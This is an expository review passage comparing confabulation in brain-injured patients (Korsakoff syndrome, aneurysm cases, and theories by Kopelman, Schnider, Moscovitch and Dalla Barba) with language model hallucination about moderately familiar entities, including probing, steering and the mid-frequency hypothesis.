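# Clinical Confabulation and Language Model Hallucination About Moderately Known Entities

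## What do confabulation, familiarity and entity hallucination mean?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. People ask these models about particular people, places, organisations and works, which researchers call entities. Some answers are false. For example, a model may give the wrong birthplace for a minor painter, or credit a historian with a book that does not exist, as fluently as it names the capital of France. A false factual statement that a model presents as an answer is usually called a hallucination.

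Some patients with brain damage answer questions about their own lives with false memories and believe what they say. Neurologists call this confabulation, and it outwardly resembles hallucination in language models. Researchers dispute which of the two words suits the models' errors. Healthy people usually notice when they have forgotten something, but confabulating patients often do not. A model that supplies a birthplace it never learned may likewise be failing to detect that it lacks the information, although it works very differently from a brain.

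### Confabulation and the sense of knowing

*Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on the costs and benefits of everyday confabulation, describes Henry, whose memory is poor after damage to the frontal part of his brain. Henry correctly reports that he is married and has four children, but when asked how long he has been married, he says four months instead of thirty years. He explains the four children by saying he adopted them, which is also false but makes his first answer seem possible. Without meaning to deceive anyone, Henry fills the gaps in his memory with guesses that are plausible given what he does know.

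That sincerity is part of the definition. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, a report on a clinical trial, defines confabulation as the generation of false memories without intention to deceive. It adds that patients strongly resist correction and have a great feeling of rightness, which is a rapid, intuitive sense that a retrieved memory is correct. The psychiatrist Michael Kopelman distinguished provoked confabulation, which patients produce in response to questions, as Henry does, from spontaneous confabulation, which they offer unprompted. *The Science-Based Pathways to Understanding False Confessions and Wrongful Convictions* reports his view that the provoked kind is fairly common, usually temporary, and an extension of normal remembering to a weak memory trace, while the spontaneous kind is rare and may have an organic basis.

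Familiarity and recollection are terms from the psychology of healthy memory. Familiarity is the sense of having met something before, such as feeling sure you have met a fellow train passenger without being able to say where or when. Recollection is the retrieval of specific details, such as the wedding where you met and your conversation about boats. *A Roadmap for Understanding Memory* describes familiarity as the more automatic of the two and reports a proposal that it rests on a continuous signal of memory strength, so that a face can be slightly or very familiar. People recollect episodes they lived through. A language model has no such episodes, so the only part of the distinction that carries over is the difference between detecting that a name has come up before and retrieving the facts that go with it.

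Metamemory is judging the contents and reliability of one's own memory, and acting on that judgement. Someone who says "don't tell me, I know this one" is reporting a feeling of knowing, a judgement made before the answer has come. (Some memory researchers use the same phrase for plain familiarity, as *A Review of the Neural and Behavioral Consequences* notes, which can make the two literatures hard to read side by side.)

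### From a name to an answer

Suppose a user types "Where was X born?" The model first splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Names often take several tokens. In the Polish language models that Brzezinka (2026) studied in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, athletes' names took two to eight tokens with one tokenizer and four to eleven with another. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. The models Brzezinka studied had between 32 and 60 layers. Each layer recomputes every vector from the vector itself and from information that components called attention heads carry over from earlier tokens. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state.

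In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) traced what happens next in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. Early attention heads merge the parts of the name into the hidden state of its last token. Later heads extract the relevant attribute from that state and move it to the final position in the prompt. The model uses the hidden state there to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks one, appends it to the text and runs again.

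This procedure always produces a next token. Even if the hidden state at the name holds no birthplace, the last step assigns a probability to every token, and some likely town ranks near the top. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of research on the company's Claude models, likewise says that training requires a model to always guess the next word, so the hard part is getting it not to hallucinate.

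Developers teach models to decline in a later round of training on conversations, which includes examples where the right reply admits that the information is missing. Google's developers reported that such examples improved Gemma 2's factual accuracy, as Ferrando and colleagues note. Abstention means declining because the knowledge is missing or uncertain, and does not include refusals on safety grounds. Some models hardly abstain. Brzezinka audited 2,520 answers about athletes, a third of them about people who do not exist, and found two refusals and one hedged reply.

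Studies also differ in what they score as a hallucination, which makes their hallucination rates hard to compare. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) counts any specific value a model offers, even a hedged guess that is correct. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, asked models who wrote given academic papers, and their main score counts omissions as well as inventions. If a paper has three authors and the model names two of them plus someone else, there are two matches, one invention and one omission, so the score is 2/4, or 50%. By the same formula, a reply with no names would score 100%, even though it states nothing false.

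### How often has the model seen the name?

A few entities appear very often in training text, but most hardly ever appear. These rarely mentioned entities are called the long tail. Among the 1.92 million papers in Zhong and colleagues' collection, for example, the median paper has seven citations, 37% have two or fewer, and only 178 have more than 4,096.

Where it begins is a matter of convention. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) groups entities by the average monthly views of their Wikipedia pages, with cut-offs at 1,000 and 100,000. *TailNLG* (2026) counts the statements about each entity in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and treats the top fifth, which account for 80% of all statements, as the head.

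A mid-frequency entity is one that a model has seen often enough to recognise the name, but too rarely to recall many facts about it reliably. Which entities qualify depends on the model, so no fixed number of page views can define the category. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), three recent models indicated that they recognised 93 to 99% of a sample of public figures, including at least 89% of the third with the fewest page views. For the people they recognised, they gave the right age at least 97% of the time but the right country of residence only 87 to 88% of the time. Mid-frequency people for models like these must be far more obscure than they were for models of a few years ago. Reports of recognition also need checking, since two of the three models indicated that they recognised 14 to 20% of a set of invented names.

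The natural way to measure an entity's frequency would be to count its mentions in the training text. Most commercial developers keep that text private, so researchers count something else and hope that it correlates with the number of mentions.

When the text is public, researchers can count how often an entity appears, but the counts can be wrong. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) used entity linking, in which software matches phrases to the entities they refer to, to count documents containing both the entity in a question and the entity in its answer. The software misses some mentions. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) drops every entity with a count of zero because a zero may mean a failed link or a gap in the corpus. Searching for exact strings avoids entity linking, but Zhong and colleagues found that the resulting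 counts are highly sensitive to capitalization and punctuation.

Wikipedia page views are the most common substitute. They measure what people look up, which is related to but different from what people write about. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, compared page views with counts in the complete 7.4-trillion-token training text of OLMo, a fully open model. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.755 over 2,000 entities, but only 0.10 among the rarest and 0.41 among the most frequent. Much of the high overall figure comes from the sampling, because the team kept only the 200 rarest and 200 most frequent of 5,000 entities of each type, and any sensible measure can tell those two groups apart. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge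 Updating* (2026) did not restrict its sample this way and found a rank correlation of 0.35 between page views and mentions in a sample of Wikipedia text, over 35,868 entities. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) found an even lower rank correlation, 0.26, between Wikidata entries and counts in a real training corpus, which is a reason for caution about tail definitions based on Wikidata.

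For academic work, familiarity can be estimated from citation counts. Zhong and colleagues showed that these rise with web search hits and with counts in two open corpora. They preferred citations because the other measures are so noisy. For example, a paper titled "Is this tragic or comic" has no citations and 49 million search hits. Citations are a poorer guide to people. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models about thousands of entities and found that citation measures explain only about a fifth of the variation in whether models recognise a researcher. Having one's name attached to a well-known method or prize-winning paper helps much more than being on a long author list. Even for papers, citation counts don't always predict hallucination. They were almost the same for hallucinated and sound answers in *Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)*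 (2025), a dataset of questions about language-technology papers.

Another weakness of all these measures, which matters a good deal for the middle band, is that they mostly count how often a name appears rather than how often the fact being asked about appears. For example, the training text may mention a footballer's club ten thousand times and his birthplace twice.

### Probes, steering and AUROC

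Researchers can test whether a model registers a name as familiar by using a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from the model's hidden states. The probe in Brzezinka (2026), *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, is a logistic regression on the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model begins its answer. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the entity is real. Brzezinka fits the weights on some names and tests them on others.

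A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Steering tests whether it does. The researcher picks a direction *d* in the space of hidden states, replaces a hidden state *h* with *h* + α*d*, where α sets the strength of the push, and watches whether the model starts or stops declining to answer. The direction may come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits a hidden state into many components, or latents, which often have a readable meaning. Ferrando and colleagues used values of α that made the added vector about twice as long as the hidden state. A change in behaviour after such a large push shows what a direction can do, but it is weaker evidence about what the direction does when the model runs normally.

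The standard score for a probe is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. If a probe gives three real people scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two invented people 0.6 and 0.2, there are six pairs of one real and one invented person. The real person scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

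AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all five would leave it unchanged. It therefore does not measure calibration, the agreement between confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. A calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. An AUROC of 0.5 is also not always the fair baseline. In Brzezinka's first study, the number of tokens in a name alone separated famous athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.68.

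### The mid-frequency hypothesis

The hypothesis is that a model that has learned to abstain tends to decline questions about names it does not recognise, but recognising a name turns this tendency off. It also holds that a model needs fewer mentions in the training text to recognise a name than to recall a particular fact about the entity. For some entities, the model would therefore recognise the name but fail to recall the fact, and make up a plausible answer instead of declining. Anthropic reports misfires of this kind in Claude, in which a familiar name suppresses a default "don't know" response even though the model has learned nothing else about the person.

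Imagine three people. Lena Marchetti is a film star whose birthplace appears in thousands of articles. Tobias Renn is a potter who turns up in a few dozen exhibition notices, one of which mentions where he was born. Orla Quistgaard does not exist. A user asks a model where each of them was born. The chance of a hallucination is the chance that the model answers at all, multiplied by the chance that its answer, if it gives one, is wrong. With made-up numbers:

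| Entity | Chance of answering | Chance that an answer is wrong | Hallucination rate | Rate if the model always answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marchetti (famous) | 99% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Renn (moderately known) | 90% | 60% | 54% | 60% |
| Quistgaard (unknown) | 10% | 98% | 10% | 98% |

The peak in the middle comes entirely from abstention. If a model never declines to answer, its hallucination rate rises as names get rarer. This is the more common view, and *PhantomBench* (2026) treats it as well established that models are more likely to fabricate when a concept is rarer in the training data. Both claims can be true, of different models. It would count against the hypothesis if models that do abstain still hallucinated most about the rarest names, or if changing the familiarity signal did not change their willingness to answer.

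Testing it requires sampling people like Renn, but several study designs leave them out. Mozafari and colleagues kept only the two ends of their frequency range. Ferrando and colleagues counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded everything in between. For his first study, Brzezinka chose famous people, invented people, and real people so obscure that the models almost certainly could not describe them. His second study covers the whole range, with 1,200 real entities in ten bands of page views.

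The comparison with patients is about function, specifically whether both patients and models give an answer because a check on retrieval has failed. It does not depend on a model experiencing anything when a name is familiar, or on any part of the model being built like a brain. A name is "familiar" to a model if the model's hidden states for it differ measurably from those for names absent from its training data. Henry, by contrast, feels that he is right about his four months of marriage.

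## When do patients confabulate, and why?

The Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described confabulation in the 1880s, mainly in malnourished people who drank heavily. Korsakoff syndrome results from a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1). Patients learn almost nothing new and often lose memories going back 25 years or more, but their other mental abilities remain largely intact. Some also produce false memories.

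Another common cause is a ruptured aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery wall, on the anterior communicating artery at the base of the frontal lobes. The bleeding often damages the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, and the overlapping ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. Surgeons often close the aneurysm with a metal clip. The clip can rule out an MRI scan (McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues, 2018, *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*), so it can be hard to establish exactly which tissue a patient has lost.

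Head injuries, strokes and lack of oxygen can also cause confabulation. In *Forms of confabulation*, Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues (2012) studied 29 patients in Geneva with severe memory loss, ten of whom acted on their false memories as well as telling them. Of those ten, four had a ruptured aneurysm of the anterior communicating artery, two had Korsakoff syndrome, two had been deprived of oxygen, one had a stroke and one had encephalitis (inflammation of the brain). *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* reports that confabulation is rarer in Alzheimer's disease than in frontotemporal dementia.

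Researchers disagree about how much the location of the damage matters. Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, reports that every known patient who acted on false memories after a well-defined injury had damage to the rear middle part of the orbitofrontal cortex or to a region directly connected to it. Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015), in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, count more than 20 regions, at the front and the back of the brain, where damage has been linked to confabulation. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because Schnider's covers only patients who act on their false memories, and much of the brain connects directly to the orbitofrontal cortex.

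*Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (Kopelman, 2023) describes C, a 61-year-old man whom a neighbour found collapsed on the pavement in the early 2000s. C admitted to drinking a bottle of whisky a day. He was in hospital in central London but said he was on the coast of Essex. He gave his age as 42 and the year as 1976, and named Margaret Thatcher as prime minister and Richard Nixon as president, although neither was in office that year. After ten weeks on the ward, he said he had been there for two days. He also said his brother had emigrated, but the brother was visiting him every week.

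Much of what C said had once been true. He said he had recently married a local girl in Lancaster, but he had married long ago and had since separated from his wife. On a test of facts about his own life, he scored 21 out of 21 for childhood and zero for recent years. He confabulated for at least 12 weeks. Kopelman notes that unprompted confabulation usually subsides between nine months and three years after it begins, though some patients continue to give false answers to questions.

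Most confabulations sound ordinary. While waiting for a brain scan, a patient known as MG told the radiologist that he had come to the hospital to accompany a friend to the neurology department. There was no friend, but the radiologist suspected nothing. In one study that Dalla Barba and La Corte cite, fewer than 5% of confabulations were bizarre or fantastic. An exception was one of the Geneva patients, who said that armed soldiers had landed in his garden by helicopter to kill him because he was a spy.

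### Kopelman's two types

In his 1987 paper *Two Types of Confabulation*, Kopelman distinguished provoked from spontaneous confabulation. He asked patients with Korsakoff syndrome or Alzheimer's disease to retell a short story, and compared their mistakes with those of healthy people who retold it after a much longer delay. The healthy people, whose memory of the story had weakened by then, made similar mistakes. This result is the basis for his view that provoked confabulation is an extension of normal remembering. Remembering always involves some reconstruction, as Psychiatric Times' *confabulation bridge between neurology and psychiatry* explains, and the reconstruction goes wrong when little of the original memory is left. Kopelman suggested that spontaneous confabulation arises when a patient has frontal damage as well as amnesia, so that memories come back incoherently and out of context.

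The story test supports the claim about provoked confabulation much better than the claim about spontaneous confabulation, because any mistake in retelling a story on request is by definition provoked. It also does not show whether mistakes in a memory test have the same cause as false answers about one's own life. Nahum and colleagues found that they probably do not. The number of wrong words each patient added when recalling a list was unrelated to every other form of confabulation. The patient who gave the most false answers to a questionnaire, 21, added only one wrong word, while another patient added none and gave seven false answers.

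Nahum and colleagues therefore prefer four categories: wrong words or details in memory tests, false answers in conversation ("momentary confabulations"), fantastic stories, and false beliefs that patients act on. A retired psychiatrist in Schnider's paper showed the last kind, called behaviourally spontaneous confabulation, when she kept leaving her therapy sessions because she believed she worked at the clinic and had patients to see. Dalla Barba and La Corte also find Kopelman's division too coarse, because it leaves some confabulations unclassified.

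Spontaneous confabulation does not seem to be just a more severe form of the provoked kind. While recruiting for the clinical trial *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, researchers in Granada met 24 patients who confabulated spontaneously. They excluded two because an interview designed to provoke confabulations produced none in them.

### Questions that most confabulators do not answer

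The psychologist Gianfranco Dalla Barba designed that interview, which exists in several versions. The Spanish one has 60 questions. Some are about the patient's recent life (what they ate for dinner last night), lasting facts (their address) or general knowledge. Others are questions that almost nobody could answer, such as who won the World Cup in 1977, what the patient did on 13 March 1985, or what "adikapo" means. Healthy people normally say they don't know.

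Dalla Barba and La Corte report that patients who confabulate about last night's dinner will generally admit that they do not know what they did on 13 March 1985 or who was president of Mexico in 1975. If patients simply filled every gap in memory, they should confabulate most on these questions, where a gap is certain.

The Geneva group tested this by asking each patient 15 questions about things that do not exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" and "What is a watercove?" Of the 25 patients with a score, 20 invented no answers. The other five invented 15 in total, which is 4% of all the questions put to the 25 patients. Even the man with the spy stories invented answers to only five of his 15 questions.

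Not all of these patients confabulated heavily, however. Nahum and colleagues found that those who gave more false answers in general were also more likely to fill gaps. Fifteen patients completed both the questions about non-existent things and Dalla Barba's questionnaire, and the three who gave the most false answers on the questionnaire all described at least one thing that does not exist. The questionnaire has "don't know" questions of its own, which may explain part of this link.

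Kopelman gave an English translation of Dalla Barba's questions to C and to AB, an earlier patient with equally florid confabulation. He compared them with D, who had damage to the temporal lobes, E, who had damage to the middle of the frontal lobes, and two healthy people. These are the numbers of false answers he recorded:

| Type of question | C | AB | D | E | Healthy (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
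| Events in one's own life | 11 | 15.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Events in one's own life, "don't know" expected | 5 | 7.5 | 0 | 5 | 2.0 |
| General knowledge | 2 | 7.8 | 1 | 0 | 5.0 |
| General knowledge, "don't know" expected | 1 | 1.3 | 0 | 2 | 2.0 |

C and AB invented slightly fewer answers than the healthy people did to unanswerable questions of general knowledge, but more to unanswerable questions about their own lives. Asked about a period he could not be expected to recall, C said he had been working as an aircraft technician, a job he had held 30 years before. But E, whom Kopelman classes as non-confabulating, gave as many false answers of this kind as C. These results suggest that confabulators reliably admit ignorance of facts about the world, but less reliably admit it about forgotten days in their own past. The numbers are small, however, and the comparison group was only two healthy people.

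Patients in the Granada trial also left many memory gaps unfilled. They gave about 18 false answers on average to the 60 interview questions. In a separate test of recently learned material, given before any treatment, they gave no answer on 26 to 30 of 72 occasions.

A likely explanation is that a false answer needs something to start from. "What did you have for dinner last night?" brings to mind the patient's usual dinner, but "Who is Princess Lolita?" brings nothing to mind. The mid-frequency hypothesis about language models predicts a similar pattern, with invention where a name is familiar and abstention where it is not. It remains an inference, though, because these studies recorded what patients answered and not what came to mind first. (Feeling-of-knowing tests, which ask people to predict what they would recognise, come closer to measuring the judgement itself.)

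At least one patient did fill almost every gap in his memory. Dalla Barba and Decaix (2009), in *Do you remember what you did on March 13, 1985?*, describe LM, who had Korsakoff syndrome. He consistently gave false answers to questions about his own past that healthy people and other confabulators cannot answer, such as what he was wearing on the first day of summer in 1979. They call his condition confabulatory hypermnesia, meaning an apparent excess of memory. They could not trace it to a more basic mental deficit or to a particularly unusual pattern of brain damage.

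In the abstract of their paper, Dalla Barba and Decaix mention only questions about LM's own life. According to a longer account quoted in a blog post, *just making it up or your memory hates* (2009), he also invented answers about public events. Asked who won the Palme d'Or at Cannes in 1980, he named Fernandel, a comic actor who had died in 1971. When asked about his own life, he said he had eaten steak with french fries on a Tuesday two weeks earlier and had spent 13 March 1985 in the Sénart forest. The Cannes answer is weak evidence because it is a single answer in a second-hand account, but it suggests that the problem was not confined to his personal past. LM is important mainly as a contrast, because Dalla Barba and Decaix thought his willingness to answer anything was unusual enough to deserve its own name.

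### Embarrassment, wishes and planning

The oldest explanation of confabulation is that patients fill gaps in memory to avoid embarrassment. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* recounts that in 1901 the German psychiatrist Karl Bonhoeffer distinguished a "confabulation of embarrassment", which covers a gap, from a dream-like spontaneous kind. The best evidence for a version of this view comes from the Geneva data, where the patients who confabulated most in answer to questions were also somewhat more likely to describe things that do not exist. But this correlation shows only that some patients answer too readily, not that they feel embarrassed. If embarrassment were the main cause, patients would have to be fairly consistently more embarrassed by forgetting last night's dinner than by not knowing who Princess Lolita is. That may be true of some patients, but embarrassment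 cannot explain why the psychiatrist walked out of therapy to look for her patients.

The neuropsychologist Aikaterini Fotopoulou proposes a different motive. She argues that amnesia weakens the controls on memory, and patients' wishes then influence which false memories come up, so their confabulations tend to present their situation as better than it is. Her doctoral thesis is titled *Confabulation: Constructing motivated memories* (2005). She and her colleagues later found a positive emotional bias in patients' confabulations, and another group found a similar bias in confabulators' false recall and recognition.

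Unpleasant confabulations are a problem for this account. One of the Geneva patients believed that he had to arrange the funeral of his wife and daughter, although both visited him regularly. In *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (2016), Liverani, Manuel and colleagues in Schnider's group tested whether pleasant material disrupts the brain mechanism that they think fails in patients who act on false memories. They showed pleasant and neutral photographs to 19 healthy people while recording their brains' electrical activity. The signal associated with this mechanism was equally strong for both kinds of picture. That is evidence against one route by which wishes might cause confabulation, but the participants were healthy, and wishes could still affect which memory a patient retrieves. The motivational account is better at explaining what some patients say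 than why they confabulate.

A third proposal is that patients confabulate when amnesia combines with a failure of executive functions, the abilities that people use to plan, switch between tasks and suppress unsuitable responses. C's case fits this proposal, since he was severely impaired on a test of sorting cards by a rule that changes partway through and on a test of naming words that begin with a given letter. In Geneva, false answers to questions were also associated with poor mental flexibility.

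Many amnesic patients have executive problems but don't confabulate. Nahum and colleagues report that among patients with equally severe amnesia, executive tests did not separate those who acted on false memories from the rest. Dalla Barba and La Corte also cite cases of confabulation without executive impairment, and conclude that such impairment is neither necessary nor sufficient for confabulation. Poor flexibility probably makes it harder for a patient to reconsider an answer, but some more specific failure must explain why the false memory isn't rejected in the first place.

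### The feeling of rightness

Two groups have tried to identify that failure. Morris Moscovitch and Asaf Gilboa locate it in strategic retrieval, the process of deliberately searching for a memory and checking what the search finds. In *Confabulation*, Moscovitch (1995) called the disorder "honest lying".

In their theory, a cue such as "dinner" first brings up associated memories automatically. A rapid, unconscious check of whether a memory suits the question then produces a stronger or weaker feeling of rightness. If the feeling is strong, the person answers; otherwise, they search further in a slower, more deliberate process and test the memory against other knowledge. In confabulating patients, the rapid check gives a strong feeling of rightness to a memory that does not suit the question, or the slower process fails to correct the mistake. Some patients may have both problems. A failure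 of the rapid check would explain why patients who could work out that they are wrong often never try, since they have no sense that anything needs checking.

In the most telling experiment, Gilboa and colleagues asked patients to retell well-known fairy tales and Bible stories. Patients who confabulated added more false details than other patients did. Moscovitch and a colleague had earlier used cue words to prompt memories of personal experiences and historical events, and the confabulators again made more errors. Nahum and colleagues count these results in the theory's favour. The results also suggest that the failure isn't limited to memories of one's own life. A mistake about Cinderella, for example, cannot come from confusing one period of life with another, because the events in the story never happened to the patient.

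Dalla Barba and La Corte object that any such theory needs a homunculus, a little person in the frontal lobes who already knows which memories are true and lets only those through. This objection is too strong. A thermostat responds to temperature without understanding it, and a check on memory could likewise use simple signs, such as how quickly a memory came back or how well it fits the question, without access to the truth. A more serious problem is that much of the evidence for an abnormal feeling of rightness comes from patients' insistence on their false answers, which the feeling is meant to explain. To avoid this circularity, researchers have to measure the feeling separately from the answers.

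A related theory is that confabulation results from poor source monitoring, which is the ability to tell whether a memory comes from an experience, from someone else's account or from imagination. The evidence for this theory is weaker, because Marcia Johnson and colleagues found that a confabulating patient did as badly on tests of source monitoring as patients with frontal lobe damage who did not confabulate.

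### Schnider's reality filter

Armin Schnider, who leads the Geneva group, proposes a more specific mechanism. People constantly have thoughts about the past, present and future, and according to Schnider, the orbitofrontal cortex signals which of them do not apply to the present. When this signal fails, a patient can mistake an old memory of going to work for something they have to do today.

His main experiment uses a long series of pictures, some of which appear twice. In the first run, participants say whether they have already seen each picture. They can rely entirely on familiarity, because only the repeated pictures look familiar. In the second run, the same pictures appear in a new order, and participants say whether they have already seen each one *in this run*. Every picture is now familiar, so familiarity is no longer enough. Healthy people make very few mistakes in the second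 run.

Relias Media's *A Mechanism of Confabulation Revealed* summarises a 1999 study in which Schnider and Radek Ptak gave this task to six confabulating patients, 12 other amnesic patients and ten healthy people. All the amnesic patients did worse than the healthy people, but only the confabulators wrongly recognised more and more pictures from one run to the next, even when the runs were 30 minutes apart. They took a picture's familiarity as proof that it had just appeared.

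Several other findings point the same way. Patients who regained the ability to do the task also stopped confabulating and acting on false beliefs. Healthy people doing the task show activity in the part of the orbitofrontal cortex where patients' damage overlaps most. The brain responds differently to the critical pictures after only 200 to 300 milliseconds, before it shows signs of recognising them. Schnider thinks the filter reuses a very old learning mechanism called extinction, by which an animal stops expecting a reward that no longer comes. In line with this, patients who acted on their false memories learned as well as other amnesic patients which of two faces would have a target on its nose, but had more trouble switching to the other face when the rule changed. A mechanism that reacts when an expected event fails to happen can also act as a check without needing a homunculus.

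Dalla Barba and La Corte think that 200 to 300 milliseconds is too short for the brain to verify a memory such as having eaten at a restaurant last night. Schnider can reply that the filter acts before the person has recognised the memory, and does not verify its content. Dalla Barba and La Corte also object that the experiments cover minutes, whereas patients confuse periods decades apart. This objection is harder to answer, because nobody has shown that the same mechanism handles both.

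The theory also has a limited range. In the Geneva study, failing both of the group's tests of the filter was strongly associated with acting on false memories, but false answers to questions were associated with only one of the tests, and also with poor flexibility and gap-filling. It's hard to see how a filter for the present could explain mistakes in fairy tales. This theory has the strongest experimental support of any, but the support concerns patients like the psychiatrist, who try to live in a past reality. It applies much less to patients who calmly give false answers but don't act on them.

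### Habits mistaken for events

Dalla Barba considers confabulation a disorder of temporal consciousness, the awareness that lets people remember their past as their own, know where they are in the present and imagine their future. He separates it from knowing consciousness, which deals with facts, including facts about time. A patient may know who the president is and when the next election is but be unable to recall or imagine any event in his own life.

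According to the theory, temporal consciousness normally picks out unique events, such as yesterday's walk. Memories of particular events are fragile, and brain damage can destroy them or make them inaccessible. Habits and often-repeated facts leave more stable traces, so temporal consciousness uses these instead, and the patient experiences a routine as a particular event. For example, a man in hospital who is asked what he did yesterday says that he went to work.

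Dalla Barba's group tested the theory's central claim directly with a recognition task of four runs, in which people saw some items once and others four times. Confabulating patients mistook the repeated items for ones they had seen only once. Amnesic patients who did not confabulate did not make this mistake. The result also fits what clinicians hear every day. But a poor check on familiar memories could produce the same errors, so the result does not show that a disorder of temporal consciousness causes them.

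Dalla Barba and La Corte also hold that temporal consciousness depends on the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobes. Their theory therefore predicts that patients who have completely lost the hippocampus on both sides will be amnesic but never confabulate. They cite a review of 79 confabulating patients with no hippocampal damage, and another 28 cases with a normal hippocampus. Schnider disagrees, writing that hippocampal damage in confabulating patients is often absent but can be maximal. Among his examples is a young lawyer with encephalitis who desperately searched for her files because she believed she was due in court. Dalla Barba and La Corte reply that the inflammation in the relevant study was severe in the left hippocampus but only mild in the right. They accept that a documented case of confabulation in a patient with no working hippocampus on either side would refute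 their theory.

Unanswerable questions are also a difficulty for the idea that patients mistake routines for events. A patient asked about 13 March 1985 could easily offer a routine, as C did when he talked about his job, but most don't. *Do you remember what you did on March 13, 1985?* proposes that LM had an "expanded" temporal consciousness, which went beyond the limits of time and detail that other confabulators stay within. This describes what was unusual about him but does not explain how other patients know where the limits are. If LM really did answer the question about Cannes, the description is also incomplete, because a film prize has nothing to do with his personal past.

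MG's imaginary friend is also a problem for the theory, since there is no evidence that MG ever accompanied anyone to a neurology department. Dalla Barba and La Corte suggest that when no habit fits, a partly damaged hippocampus supplies the best available explanation of the patient's situation. MG found himself in a hospital without a reason for being there, and accompanying a friend gave him one. The suggestion is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because the theory can then accommodate almost any plausible confabulation.

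### Confabulations that happen to be true

All these theories concern how patients come to believe false things, and most clinical definitions require a confabulation to be false. Some philosophers think this requirement is a mistake. Suppose a patient remembers nothing of last night but is sure he ate chicken, because he used to eat it every evening, and the hospital did serve chicken. His brain did exactly what it would have done if the hospital had served fish. It would be odd to say that he confabulated in one case and remembered in the other.

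Michaelian (2016), in *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, argues that an apparent memory is a confabulation when the process that produced it is unreliable, meaning that it does not tend to produce accurate memories. A confabulation can therefore be false or happen to be true. He calls the true ones veridical confabulations and compares them to a hallucination that happens to match the scene in front of the person. Remembering is accurate and comes from a reliable process. Misremembering is an error by a normally reliable process, as when healthy people study a list of related words and recall another word that fits the theme but was not on the list.

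*A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* (2017) also holds that confabulations can be accurate, but for a different reason. On a causal theory, remembering an event requires a link from the original experience to the present memory. The patient's belief about last night's chicken comes from earlier dinners, so he is not remembering last night even though he is right about it. Michaelian objects that a missing link is not enough to make something a confabulation. Someone who has forgotten a holiday, reads about it in a diary and later mistakes what she read for a memory also lacks the link, but she is relearning, not confabulating. His own account distinguishes relearning from confabulation by also considering whether the process took place within the person or depended on an outside source.

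The definition in terms of reliability also has a problem, because reliability depends on which questions are asked. A patient who always answers from his old habits may be right about his breakfast nearly every day and wrong about almost everything else, and it is not obvious whether he has one unreliable process or a reliable one that he sometimes misapplies. Still, counting false answers does not measure how often a patient's memory checks have failed, since some failures produce true answers. The same problem arises when researchers count a language model's false answers.

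### Treating confabulation

If confabulation results from a failure to check, teaching patients to check should reduce it. Before the Granada trial, its researchers knew of only two attempts at treatment, each with one patient, which took 51 and 76 sessions. In both, therapists systematically corrected the patient's behaviour. The Granada team built a shorter treatment around the same idea.

Patients had treatment three times a week for three weeks. In each session, a patient studied 12 items, such as words, pictures of objects, news stories, or photographs and sentences about events in the patient's or the therapist's life. The patient tried to recall them immediately and again after ten minutes. After each attempt, the therapist went through every answer and corrected every mistake by showing the original item again, so the patient could see the error. The therapist also told patients to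 pay closer attention, to think before answering, and to say nothing rather than guess.

The trial had 20 patients, all of whom had been confabulating for at least three months. Ten received the treatment immediately, and the other ten spent three weeks on a waiting list. Researchers tested both groups before and after these three weeks, on different material and without feedback. The average number of confabulations fell from 30.0 to 8.1 in the treated group and rose from 29.9 to 35.5 in the waiting group. Five patients from the waiting list later received the treatment, and their average after it was 11.0. Relatives also reported fewer arguments and less need for supervision at home. Nine of the ten patients in the treated group stopped acting on their false memories altogether.

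The patients' correct answers rose from 22.0 before the treatment to 42.6 afterwards, in effect replacing most of their confabulations. They did not improve by answering less, since their unanswered questions fell only from 26.3 to 22.3, a difference that was not statistically significant. By contrast, patients on the waiting list left fewer questions unanswered over time and confabulated more.

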